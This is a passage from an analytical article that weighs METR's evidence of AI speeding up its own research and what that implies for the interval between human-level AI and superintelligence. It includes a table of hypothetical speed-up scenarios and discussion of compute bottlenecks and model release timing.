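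OpenAI's records of its own research give another reason for caution. Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is far too weak to sustain itself, read the company's chart of performance on real research tasks as roughly flat in September 2026, while scores on ordinary tests kept rising. Real research tasks are often vague, and it may take weeks to tell whether an answer is good. METR's result is about well-specified tasks, so both findings could be correct. If so, AI is improving quickly at the parts of research that are easy to state and check, but slowly at deciding what is worth doing.

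That combination could still double the pace of progress for a while, since AI research involves a lot of coding and testing. But the work left to humans would take up a growing share of each project's time, which would limit further speed-up.

### What an early speed-up implies about the interval

METR's results fit several very different futures. The following table gives invented cases in which progress is already twice as fast as before when human-level AI arrives. The last two columns show how long superintelligence would then take if it would have taken three or ten years at the old pace.

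| What happens to the pace after human-level AI | Three years' progress away | Ten years' progress away |
|---|---|---|
| Stays doubled for a year, then returns to the old pace | 2 years | 9 years |
| Stays doubled | 1½ years | 5 years |
| Doubles again every year | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| Doubles again every six months | 10 months | 1.5 years |

One year of data at about twice the old growth rate isn't enough to tell whether the feedback is compounding. That would require knowing whether the new rate is itself rising, and METR's main estimate only compares average growth rates before and after October 2025. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further in recent months, but the published evidence doesn't show how strong those signs are.

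The results do make a very weak feedback loop less plausible. Davidson and Houlden allowed for an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times once AI takes over the research. Cotra estimates that software at Anthropic is already improving two to three times as fast as before, while people still do the most important work. If that is right, full automation should bring a larger speed-up than the lowest values in Davidson and Houlden's range, and superintelligence should follow human-level AI sooner than those values imply.

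How much larger the speed-up could get depends on experiments. By Cotra's formula, if computing for experiments stays fixed, making research ten times as fast takes a hundred times as much labour, and the 250-fold speed-up that *AI 2027* assumed late in its takeoff would take 62,500 times as much. Automated researchers could perhaps supply a hundred times the labour quite soon, but supplying 62,500 times would probably need far more computers or much more efficient software. METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident in this, as its view changed several times during the assessment, and a shortage of computing that hardly matters at twice the old pace might matter a great deal at twenty times.

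The timing of Anthropic's unreleased models is some evidence against a gap of only days between human-level AI and superintelligence. METR lists three such models, with training runs that ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Even with AI already speeding up its own development, new models came about one or two months apart, so a gap of days would require developers to skip further training runs or shorten them greatly.

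The results count against the narrow claim that AI can't meaningfully speed up the research that produces better AI. They have less bearing on the argument that superintelligence would take decades to follow human-level AI, because that argument depends mostly on physical trials being slow.

Repeating METR's measurement would help, but with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, a rise in the true figure from 2 to 2.5 could easily go unnoticed. If the feedback is compounding as fast as the AI Futures Project thinks, the pace should be well above three times the old rate before the end of 2027, and even a rough measurement would show that.
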